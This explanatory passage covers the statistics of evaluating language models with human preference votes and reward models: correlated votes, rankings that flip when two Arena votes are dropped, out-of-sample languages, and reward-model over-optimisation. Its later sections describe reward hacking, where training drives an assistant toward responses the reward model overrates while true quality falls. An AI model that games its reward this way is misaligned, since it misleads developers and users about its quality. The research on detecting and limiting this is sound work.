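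Large datasets can come from few people. Chiang and colleagues list 338,704 conversations from 143 users in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, or about 2,400 per user. Arena had 2.7 per user at the time. If the users in Anthropic's dataset contributed equally, a correlation of 0.01 between judgements from the same user would make the dataset equivalent to about 13,700 independent judgements.

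Dependence between votes also inflates false positives. Luo and Liu simulated 18 equally good items and 54 pairs, with nine votes per pair. When votes on the same pair had a correlation of 0.10, a nominal 5% test that assumed independence found differences in 59% of cases. Each pair's result had only 1.8 times the variance the test assumed, but the test pooled this excess over all the pairs. Luo and Liu's test treats each pair as a single result. Its error rate stayed at 5%, but it had less power than the standard test when the votes were independent.

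Treating the rater as the sampling unit also works for an anytime-valid test. The developer draws raters at random, asks each for a fixed number of votes, and bets once on each rater's share of votes for B. The next rater's expected share then doesn't depend on earlier raters' votes, so the bets are fair. The effective sample size is the number of raters, so a developer who wants to stop early should recruit more raters and ask each for fewer votes.

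This also changes the target from the average vote to the average person. In Chen and colleagues' data, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes. If those voters prefer B 70% of the time and everyone else 45% of the time, B wins 50.5% of the votes but only 45.3% when every person counts equally. The developer has to decide which figure matters before collecting the votes.

### Two votes out of 57,477

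In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes a ranking. They estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. On a Chatbot Arena dataset, removing two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, one of these GPT-4 versions had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

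| Data | Votes removed to change first place | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 | 3,355 |

The refitting confirms that these changes are real, but the search can miss smaller sets. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it has carefully written questions and expert raters. It also has only six models, and first place is harder to change when the score gap is larger.

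If dropping two votes swaps the two leading models, that mostly shows they were almost tied, which a confidence interval should also show. But a significant lead can be fragile too. In a two-sided 5% test of two models, the smallest significant lead is about 1.96√n votes. That is 2% of 10,000 votes but only 0.2% of a million, and removing that many of the winner's votes would erase the lead. The error level covers random variation but not systematically wrong votes, such as those from automated accounts. Huang and colleagues cite work showing that a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million can change the top of Arena's ranking.

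They recommend checking a ranking this way before publishing it. The developer can then investigate the influential votes, but deleting them because they changed the result would again be dropping labels after seeing them. If removing a few ordinary votes swaps the leaders, the operator can report a tie.

### Prompts and people outside the sample

Even a robust result covers only the population that supplied the votes. When Chiang and colleagues described Arena, 77% of its conversations were in English. Suppose the developer tests B only on English prompts, where its true win rate is 60%, but 23% of use is in other languages. B's win rate in those languages could be anything from 0 to 100%, so its overall win rate could be anywhere from 46.2% to 69.2%. More English votes would not narrow this range, because they don't measure how B performs in other languages. To be sure that B is better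 overall without testing those languages, the developer would need an English win rate above 64.9%.

The direct remedy is to sample the missing group. If the project has some votes from every language, it can reweight them to match the intended use, though this makes the estimate less precise. The choice of weights can change the answer considerably. When Luo and Liu weighted all languages equally instead of all votes, a single score explained 49.0% of the variation in the LLaMA group, down from 79.8%.

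Reward models are also less accurate when the test prompts differ from the training data. Pukdee and colleagues fitted the last layer of a language model to 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, then tested all four versions on prompts from UltraFeedback, with a stronger reward model supplying the labels. The version trained on UltraFeedback was 82.2% accurate. Those trained on Anthropic's dataset and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus more on safety, were 74.0% and 74.8% accurate. Testing each version on held-out pairs from its own dataset would not have measured this difference.

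### A small error that training can find

Training an assistant with a reward model can itself cause a population shift, because it moves the assistant's responses towards those that the reward model scores highly, including any that it overrates. Suppose almost all responses deserve a score of 0.8 and get it, but one odd kind, which makes up one response in 10,000, deserves 0 and gets 1. The reward model's average error is only 0.0001, and a test on 1,000 random comparisons has an 82% chance of containing no odd response. But an assistant trained to get the highest possible score would give only odd responses, and the average score its responses deserve would fall from 0.8 to 0.

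*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2024 paper by Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, studies this problem in general. It measures harm as regret, which is how far the trained system's true average reward falls short of the best achievable. If the test data give every possible response some probability, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. In the example, an average error below 0.00008 would be enough, because the reward model could not then score odd responses as highly as ordinary ones. But the rarer the bad responses are, the smaller the error must be. The paper shows that for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can stay within that error and still lead to high regret. A language model can produce so many different responses that the required error may be too small to measure.

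Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, equal to a constant β times the KL divergence. The paper proves that similar failures can still occur with this penalty. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). In the example, a β of 0.1 makes odd responses about 7 times as common relative to ordinary ones, but they still make up less than one in a thousand responses. With a β of 0.02, they make up 69%. They also make up 69% at a β of 0.1 if the reward model scores them 1.8 instead of 1, although this raises its average error only to 0.00018.

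These worst-case results show that a reward model with a low average error can be dangerous, but not how often ordinary training produces one. Limiting the optimisation can also restore a guarantee. Suppose the original assistant writes n responses and the reward model picks one. If it picks a worse response than the best of the n, its errors on those two responses add up to at least the loss. The average loss is therefore at most n times the average error. With 16 responses in the example, this limit is 0.0016 and the actual loss is about 0.0013. With 10,000 responses, the limit is too high to be useful, and the actual loss is about 0.5.

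### What the experiments found

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022 with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained other reward models on its preferences and optimised against those. As Aouad and colleagues summarise the result, the gold score rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and then declined. When the optimisation consisted of picking the best of n responses, the change in the gold score closely followed

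d(a − bd), where d = √(KL divergence)

and a and b are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and has disappeared at twice that value, or four times the divergence. The experiment also varied the number of labels but found no equally clean rule for how they affect the curve, so it can't tell a developer how many labels would make a given amount of optimisation safe.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across training methods and model sizes, with the reward model's score continuing to rise while actual quality stalls or falls. Reward models that reason in text before giving a score are not necessarily more robust. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger reward models led to higher gold scores in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, while the two sizes they tried for the model being trained made little difference. In a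 later study of methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

As training changes the assistant, more of its responses are ones that the reward model overrates. The developer can collect comparisons of the latest responses and retrain the reward model on them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* says that this slows over-optimisation, but that the gains shrink with each round. The developer can also score the responses with a second reward model that was not used to train the assistant. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the two models' scores as a measure of over-optimisation. But if both models learned from the same raters, they may overrate the same responses, and the gap will then be too small.

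*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends judging the final system with held-out human judgements, prompts designed to make it fail, and safety tests. For the human judgements, the developer can freeze the trained assistant and run a new betting test against the old one on fresh prompts. This measures the win rate of the system users will get, even if the reward model made errors. The test may still miss rare failures, because a failure that appears once in 10,000 answers barely affects the win rate. The developer would need about 30,000 randomly sampled answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure, so they have to look for rare failures directly.
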